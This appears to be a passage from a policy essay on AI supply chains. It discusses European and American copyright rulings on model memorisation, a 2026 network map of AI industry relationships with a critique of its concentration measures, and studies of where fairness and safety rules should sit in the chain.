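EU law gives authors control over temporary or permanent reproduction of their work "by any means and in any form". The Munich court held on 11 November that this covers both the lyrics memorised in the model and the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI could not rely on the EU's exception for text and data mining, which permits copying for automated analysis of works to which the user has lawful access. Meese (2025) explains in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* that the court applied the exception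 to the copies made while assembling a training dataset, but not to the training itself. According to Norton Rose Fulbright's *A landmark decision in Munich*, the reason is that permanently memorising lyrics goes beyond analysing them.

The court also held OpenAI, rather than the user who types each prompt, responsible for the answers. Its reasons were that OpenAI had selected the training data, designed the models and operated them, and that the prompts were simple, according to an account of the court's press release in Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit*. Under this reasoning, the result could differ if a user goes to great lengths to extract a text.

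The court dismissed GEMA's personality claim but upheld the rest, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* reports that the judges ordered OpenAI not to reproduce the lyrics or store them on infrastructure in Germany. GEMA didn't need to show that OpenAI had trained its models in Germany, because the court considered a model running there to be a copy itself.

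### How far the rulings conflict

The London and Munich cases were too different for their rulings to be opposite answers to one question. The London case concerned an image model and photographs, and the Munich case concerned a language model and song lyrics. Popular lyrics appear in nearly identical form on many websites, so a model is probably much more likely to memorise them than an agency photograph. Most importantly, GEMA set out to prove that OpenAI's models contained its members' works, whereas Getty conceded that Stable Diffusion did not contain Getty's.

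The Munich judges could have applied their reasoning to Getty's evidence and still ruled against Getty. Smith's test might also have favoured GEMA. British law counts "storing the work in any medium by electronic means" as copying, and she asked whether the weights had ever contained a copy. If a model recited "Männer" on request, an English court would have to decide whether a pattern precise enough to reproduce a song stores it. Smith's description of weights as patterns suggests some reluctance to call this storage, but she did not have to decide the question.

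The Munich court went further in a 2026 case that GEMA brought against Suno, an American company whose model generates music. It compared a model to a JPEG picture or an MP3 recording, which is still a copy even though it discards some detail. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), from a British journalists' union branch, says this directly contradicts the Getty ruling, but that claim overlooks Getty's concession. The comparison works well for a song that the model has memorised but badly for the model as a whole, because an MP3 file exists to hold one recording, while most of what a model was trained on cannot be recovered from it.

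The Suno ruling also weakens the idea that training abroad protects developers from liability. The German judges decided that they could hear the claim over Suno's training even though it took place in the United States. They applied the American doctrine of fair use and found that the training infringed copyright. They also found that Suno had bypassed YouTube's download restrictions to take the songs. Getty's difficulty in London therefore arose partly from which claims an English court would hear and which law it would apply, and other courts can approach both questions differently.

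### Appeals and other courts

Smith gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy". She thought reasonable lawyers could differ on the point, and no court had considered it for an AI model. She refused Stability permission to appeal over the trade marks. Getty took its argument to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. The court does not seem to have ruled by early December. Even a complete win for Getty would not settle whether training in Britain is lawful, because Getty gave up that claim.

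OpenAI's case is pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich. Grünecker's *AI and Copyright Law* (2025) notes that the lower court could have asked the EU's Court of Justice how to interpret the directives but saw no need to. A Hungarian court did ask, in a dispute between the web publisher Like Company and Google over the Gemini chatbot. That dispute is the Court of Justice's first case on generative AI.

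The Court's Advocate General, an adviser whose opinion does not bind the judges, recommended on 3 November 2026 that the judges decline to answer the questions about training. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, considers these questions hypothetical because nothing suggests that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and because the publisher's right covers "online use" of a press publication, which training is not. He discusses training anyway and thinks it involves copying, but warns that some of his views on it are provisional. On the rest of the case, he thinks a chatbot that retrieves news articles in real time may infringe publishers' rights. The Court was still deliberating after the opinion, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs*. If it follows his advice, Europe's national courts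 will continue to decide whether a model is a copy.

American courts have concentrated on fair use, which permits some unlicensed copying depending on its purpose and its effect on the market. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a case brought by authors, Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training the company's Claude models on books was fair use, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated books was not. *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic had stored more than 7 million pirated books and settled for $1.5 billion. The plaintiffs had not alleged that Claude reproduced their books for users, so the company paid for how it had obtained its data, not for anything in the model. But fair use does not protect all training. *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters’ Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that in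 September 2026 an appeals court upheld a ruling against Ross, a former competitor of Thomson Reuters in legal research.

### Who could be liable further down the chain

The baseline stage map lists authors and other rights holders at data collection. That placement is roughly right if models contain no copies of their works, although rights holders may have a separate claim when a product's output reproduces a work. If a model has memorised a work, the author may also have claims at the later stages the model passes through.

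| What an organisation does | If the model holds no copy of the work | If the model holds a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Collects works and trains on them | May be liable for copies made along the way, usually under the law of the place where it made them | May also be liable for the copy in the weights |
| Publishes the weights for download | Not liable for the model | May be liable for distributing a copy |
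| Downloads the model and runs it | Not liable for the model | May be liable for making and keeping a copy |
| Sells access to a model hosted in another country | Not liable for the model | May be liable where the servers are, but perhaps not where the customers are |

Smith's findings support the distinction between downloading a model and using it remotely. In case a higher court disagreed with her ruling on infringing copies, she recorded that downloading Stable Diffusion to British computers, which may have happened millions of times, would have counted as importing it. Using it through Stability's website would not have, because the model stayed on servers abroad.

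A hospital that wants to keep its consultations private might download an open model and run its AI scribe on its own servers. If the model has memorised a textbook, the hospital may hold an unlicensed copy of that book. The hospital did not choose the training data, probably has no list of it, and could not test the model for every book. A second hospital that sends its recordings to a model company abroad holds no such copy. Treating models as copies could therefore push customers towards renting from large providers, and so increase the concentration that worries Cobbe and colleagues. British law reduces this risk a little, since secondary infringement requires knowing, or having reason to believe, that a copy is infringing. But downloading a model also makes a new copy of whatever it contains, and ignorance is not usually a defence to direct copying.

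Authors would be able to sue someone in their own country, but that defendant often couldn't remove their work from the model. The hospital can delete the model, but only an organisation able to retrain or alter it could remove the textbook from the weights. A filter on the answers would leave the copy in place. Getty gave up its claim about outputs when Stability blocked certain prompts. On the Munich court's reasoning, a similar block by OpenAI would end the infringement in ChatGPT's answers but not the infringement in the stored model. To end that too, OpenAI would have to change the model, or at least stop storing it in Germany. The best time to act is before training, when a developer can make memorisation less likely by removing duplicates from the data.

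Location complicates the map further. The EU AI Act applies according to the market a developer supplies, but a copyright claim can depend separately on where someone copied the works, trained the model, hosts it and offers it for download. For Stable Diffusion, those places are in at least three countries. The map would also need to link each work to each model, because a single "contains copies" label for a model would mislead. The same model could contain a copy of "Männer" but not of a song that appeared only once in its training data.

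## A 2026 dataset of links between 4,520 organisations

A photographer in a copyright dispute needs a map that links her work to datasets and those datasets to models. In other disputes, the important links are between companies, such as who funds, hosts or supplies whom. Researchers have made network maps of both kinds. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, published by Sarah Cen and five colleagues in November 2026, maps 37,472 links among 4,520 companies, governments, universities and other bodies.

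### Earlier maps of datasets and models

*Ecosystem Graphs* (Bommasani, Soylu and colleagues, 2023) records 64 datasets, 128 models and 70 applications from 63 organisations, with 356 dependencies between them. For example, Stable Diffusion depends on LAION's dataset, and an image editing tool from Stability AI depends on Stable Diffusion. A map like this helps the photographer only if developers name their data. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 gave no details of the model's dataset. Bommasani and colleagues call such datasets "dark matter", because they must exist but the public knows almost nothing about them.

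Two years later, for *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected the records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. They used developers' own labels to connect each model to the ones it was derived from. One IBM model had 146 descendants over five generations.

Licence terms and documentation can get lost as models are adapted down these family trees. In about 320,000 cases of fine-tuning, the new model had a different licence from the original 15% of the time, usually a looser one. Google's Gemma licence, for instance, bans some sexual uses and requires anyone who passes on a modified version to pass on the terms too. Developers who changed it mostly chose standard open-source licences without those conditions. The page describing a derived model was also about half as long, on average, as its parent's.

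Laufer and colleagues think developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of legal enforcement. Developers could also produce the same pattern through carelessness, since they may pick a licence because it is familiar. Either way, a hospital that downloads a third-generation model may never learn what conditions the original developer set. The study covers only published models, so it provides little evidence about products built on closed models.

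### How the researchers found the links

Cen and colleagues started with 36 organisations that make large models, including OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Alibaba and Mistral. For each month since November 2022, a program searched Google for each organisation's name together with words such as "partnership", "investment" or "licensing". It searched both the general web and three business and technology news sites, and collected at most 60 results per organisation per month.

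An OpenAI language model then read each page twice. It listed every pair of related organisations, described each relationship in a sentence and copied a supporting quotation. It also labelled each relationship's type, direction and part of the industry, such as chips or data. The published dataset draws on over 13,000 documents.

To turn this into a network, the researchers merged different names for the same organisation, so that DeepMind became part of Google. They removed individual people, relationships that had ended and pairs that were only competitors. They also dropped every organisation with fewer than three entries, which cut the number from 9,699 to 4,520. Because the model read each page twice, a firm that appears in one article with one client would normally have only two entries and be dropped. Small subcontractors like this are often the hardest companies for someone tracing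 a fault to find any other way.

A "link" in the network is one type of relationship between one pair of organisations in one month. Microsoft and OpenAI account for at least 134 of the 37,472 links, because the dataset records investment between them in 48 months, partnership in 47 and supply in 39. Microsoft made fewer than 48 investments, but journalists kept mentioning them, so the number of links partly measures press attention.

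### Who matters most depends on the measure

The simplest measure is degree, the number of connections an organisation has. Another is the number of "two-hop descendants", meaning organisations one or two steps downstream, such as customers and customers' customers.

SpringRank places organisations on a scale from upstream to downstream. It treats each link as a spring that is relaxed when the supplier sits one step above the customer, then finds the positions that strain the springs least overall. If company A supplies B and B supplies C, the three end up evenly spaced, with A at the top.

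| Measure | Links counted | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Degree | All main business relationships | Google, 1,345 |
| PageRank, which favours links from well-connected organisations | All main business relationships | OpenAI, 0.051 |
| Two-hop descendants* | All main business relationships | NVIDIA, 1,817 |
| Two-hop descendants* | Supply only | Google, 1,019 |
| SpringRank | Supply only | TSMC, 1.60 |
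| SpringRank | Supply of models only | Together AI, 0.90 |

*Among the 15 organisations with the highest degree.

NVIDIA has 1,817 two-hop descendants, equal to about 40% of the network. But this measure hardly distinguishes between large companies. Google has more than six times as many connections as xAI but only about one and a half times as many two-hop descendants, because a single customer with many customers of its own can add hundreds. When only supply links are counted, Amazon (1,018) and NVIDIA (1,017) nearly tie with Google.

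A descendant also doesn't necessarily use anything that came from the company at the top of its tree. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* shows part of a tree of companies downstream of OpenAI's models. Baseten is on it because OpenAI supplies models to Microsoft and Microsoft supplies models to Baseten, but the models Baseten gets are Microsoft's own. TikTok is on the tree because its parent company, ByteDance, has used OpenAI's models, but the video generator TikTok gets from ByteDance is ByteDance's own. Someone harmed by one of those videos could correctly follow the tree from TikTok to ByteDance, then wrongly continue to OpenAI. In the counts that include all business relationships, some "descendants" may actually be suppliers, because the dataset draws the arrow from user to supplier when a company builds on another's product without a deal between them.

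The choice of 36 starting points affects the rankings too. All 15 organisations with the highest degree are among those 36. Most of them would probably rank highly on any map, but the program's monthly searches covered only the 36 starting points.

The choice of starting points may also explain the SpringRank result, even though none of its six most upstream companies was a starting point. A company the program never searched for appears mainly when it does business with companies it did search for. If it sells to them, almost all its recorded links run downstream, which makes it look far upstream. The chip manufacturer TSMC depends on ASML's machines, yet ASML is not among the top six, possibly because it had too few links to qualify for the ranking. Searches about TSMC would presumably have found more of its suppliers and lowered its score.

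### What the concentration figures measure

The concentration results cover only the 3,677 companies with established links to other companies. The overall Gini coefficient is 0.835, on a scale where 0 means every company has the same number of links and a value close to 1 means a few companies have nearly all of them. The top tenth of companies hold 80% of what the paper calls relationship strength, a count of monthly links.

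The paper also uses the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a common measure of concentration in competition policy, which is calculated here by squaring each company's share of the links and adding up the squares. For computing hardware the index is 0.054, about what it would be if 18 companies split the links equally (1/18, or about 0.056). If all 740 companies in that part of the network had equal shares, the index would be 1/740, about one-fortieth of the actual figure.

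| Links counted | Companies | Gini | Held by top tenth | Index | Equal companies that would give this index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,677 | 0.835 | 80.0% | 0.020 | 51 |
| Computing hardware | 740 | 0.881 | 85.5% | 0.054 | 18 |
| Models | 1,204 | 0.873 | 84.6% | 0.036 | 28 |
| Data | 559 | 0.764 | 71.1% | 0.026 | 38 |

A single company with 23% of the links and hundreds of others with tiny shares would give almost the same index, since 0.23² is about 0.053. The figure of 18 therefore does not mean that 18 companies control AI hardware.

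More importantly, these are shares of reported relationships, not of a market. OpenAI's commitment to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services counts the same as a small trial. Each link has two ends, so a company that took part in every reported hardware deal would have a share of only half. Cen and colleagues expect weighting companies by revenue to show more concentration, which is plausible.

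To find chokepoints, the paper groups organisations into clusters with many connections in common, then counts each organisation's connections to other clusters. In computing hardware, NVIDIA ranks first with 165, while TSMC, which makes most AI chips, ranks only eighth with 27. Reported links can be a poor guide to power because a company is a chokepoint if others can't replace it, and the number of connections doesn't measure that.

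The figure for models is equivalent to about 28 companies, fewer than the 36 model makers the search started from. The paper takes this as a sign that the market is concentrated and that its own coverage is good. Neither conclusion follows, because a search that starts from those 36 will attach most of the links it finds to them, whatever the market looks like.

The paper also concludes that concentration is rising. Two of its measures support this: the Gini coefficient and the top tenth's share both fell during 2023 and have since risen. But the paper also cites a rise in the equivalent number of equal companies, which would mean concentration was falling. The dataset is good evidence that a few companies dominate public reports of AI deals. It is weaker evidence for Cobbe and colleagues' argument that the chains themselves are consolidating around the big cloud providers.

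### When supply runs in a circle

NVIDIA has invested in xAI, whose Colossus computer runs on 100,000 NVIDIA chips. Oracle has invested in the model developer Cohere and provides it with cloud computing. Some of the money invested this way may return to the investor as payment for chips or cloud services. This can be a sensible way to finance a customer, but it can also make demand look stronger than it is.

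*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* acknowledges that "upstream" and "downstream" have no clear meaning in a cycle, where following the links leads back to the start. SpringRank likewise assigns the same score to three companies that supply one another in a ring, so it places none of them upstream of the others.

One longer cycle starts with Microsoft, which invested $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. G42 helped to found MGX, an investment firm that invested in OpenAI, which buys cloud services from Microsoft. The links do not show that the same money passed through the whole cycle. An article from March 2024 already described G42 as a founding partner of MGX, a month before Microsoft announced its investment in G42. The researchers found their examples by searching the dataset for cycles and do not say how common cycles are.

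"Upstream" and "downstream" still work for one resource at a time. Microsoft is upstream of OpenAI for computing and money, but downstream for models. Someone complaining about an answer from Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, would look upstream to OpenAI, while someone asking about the electricity used to train OpenAI's models might look upstream to Microsoft. Ordinary customers can be suppliers too. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes fine-tuning as a joint process in which the provider supplies the model and computing, and the downstream company supplies specialised data and expertise.

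Financial links matter for accountability because investors can question the companies they fund. ASML invested €1.3 billion in Mistral, for about 11% of the company, and gained a seat on its strategic committee. A map of value-chain stages would not show this advisory role. But an investor that also sells to the company is a compromised forum, because it could lose a customer by being strict.

### What the searches miss

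The program searched in English, with its location set to San Francisco, and could not read pages behind paywalls or logins. Yahoo Finance, TechCrunch and LinkedIn supplied about 40% of the pages it downloaded. About 80% of the links rest on a single document, which may be a company's own press release. Confidential contracts are missing, so two companies with no link in the dataset may still have a relationship.

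The search terms were words for deals, so the dataset includes disputes mostly by accident. Only one document from January 2026 reports that the Munich court had found OpenAI liable for copyright infringement, whereas 35 documents from April 2026 describe Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. The court ruled in November 2025, but the dataset dates each link by the article rather than the event. Anyone who used the dataset to measure disputes would greatly undercount them.

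The network also covers only organisations, so it leaves out patients and job applicants. It includes Scale AI, a company that supplies labelled data, but not the people who do the labelling, and public records document their work poorly anyway.

Even so, the dataset can help a company see a little beyond the accountability horizon. A hospital could look up the vendor of its AI scribe and might find an announcement naming the vendor's model supplier, with the source attached. It probably would not find a transcription subcontractor that nobody had announced.

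The researchers checked 50 randomly chosen relationships against their sources, comparing the article's title, the two organisations' names, the type of relationship and its status. Forty-five were right on every point. One was a completed investment recorded as proposed. They could not check the other four because two pages were no longer available, one had changed and one was in Russian.

One known error in 46 checks is a good result, but the sample is so small that the true error rate could still be above 10%. The check did not cover the direction of the links, which SpringRank and the descendant counts depend on. It also could not reveal relationships that the language model had missed.

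### Whether upstream rules work downstream

Regulators might conclude from a network map that they should act upstream, where one change might reach thousands of products, but the map doesn't show whether the effect would last. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues studied that question with mathematical models and experiments in *AI Supply Chains* (2025), which the 2026 paper cites.

Researchers trained more than 10,000 small models to tell water birds from land birds in photographs. Most of the water birds appeared against water, so a model could do reasonably well by using the background. The background stood in for a characteristic such as race or sex, which a fair model should ignore. The researchers trained "upstream" models with fairness requirements of different strengths, then adapted each one using a second fairness requirement that also varied.

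The mathematical analysis showed that a downstream developer can undo the fairness of an upstream model. But in the experiments, stronger upstream requirements made the adapted models less accurate at a given level of fairness. The upstream requirement affected the achievable results more than the downstream one did. A rule for model developers may therefore fail to guarantee fair products yet still limit what companies can build with the models.

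These results depend on how the models were adapted. The experiments retrained only the last layer of each model, and the mathematical proof makes a similar assumption. A company that retrained the whole model would have more freedom, so the upstream choice might matter less. The models were also simple image classifiers, very different from a chatbot or an AI scribe.

Hopkins and colleagues also studied explanations, such as why hiring software that combines models from several companies rejected an applicant. Each company can test only its own model, so it estimates how small changes in the input affect the output and combines this with its suppliers' estimates. Under certain assumptions, including that the errors in these estimates are random and independent, the maximum expected error grows exponentially with the length of the chain if each step can multiply it by more than one. If each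 step could double the error, a chain of four models could multiply the first supplier's error by 2³, or eight, before counting the errors added along the way.

In simulations with artificial data, longer chains produced worse explanations. Someone who followed these explanations would have had to change more than necessary to get a different decision. This is a problem for the right to an explanation under the EU AI Act, because an employer might answer an applicant honestly and still mislead them.

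### Rules that make products less safe

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) examines where in the chain to place a safety rule. In its model, a developer makes a general-purpose system with some level of safety, and a specialist then improves it for a particular use. The two companies share the revenue, which in the simplest version rises with the safety of the finished product. A regulator can set a minimum safety level for either company or both.

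An example with invented numbers illustrates the effect. Suppose each company's share of the revenue equals the final safety level, and its cost is the square of the safety it adds. If the developer reaches a safety level of 0.5 and the specialist raises it to 1.0, each makes a profit of 1.0 − 0.5² = 0.75.

| Minimum safety level | Developer's level | Final level | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
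|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 for the specialist | 0 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 0.6 for the developer, 1.2 for the specialist | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

A minimum of 0.9 for the specialist alone makes the product less safe, even though the product already exceeds that level. The developer knows that the specialist must reach 0.9 whatever happens, so it can spend nothing on safety and leave the specialist with the whole cost. The specialist then loses almost all its profit. With suitable minimums for both companies, safety rises and both earn more, because each can rely on the other to do its part.

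Laufer and colleagues find that this backfiring occurs under a wide range of conditions, but only when the rule is weak. In this example, a minimum above 1.0 for the specialist would not have lowered safety. The model assumes that safer products earn more, that companies comply with the rules, and that a single number can represent safety. The first assumption is doubtful where the people harmed are not the customers, as with job applicants or the neighbours of a data centre.

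Another assumption in the model is that the specialist can add safety but never remove it. The bird experiments, and the ease with which fine-tuning can undo a chatbot's safety training, suggest that the specialist can do both. If so, a minimum safety standard for the developer alone would guarantee even less about the finished product, which strengthens the case for regulating both the developer and the specialist.
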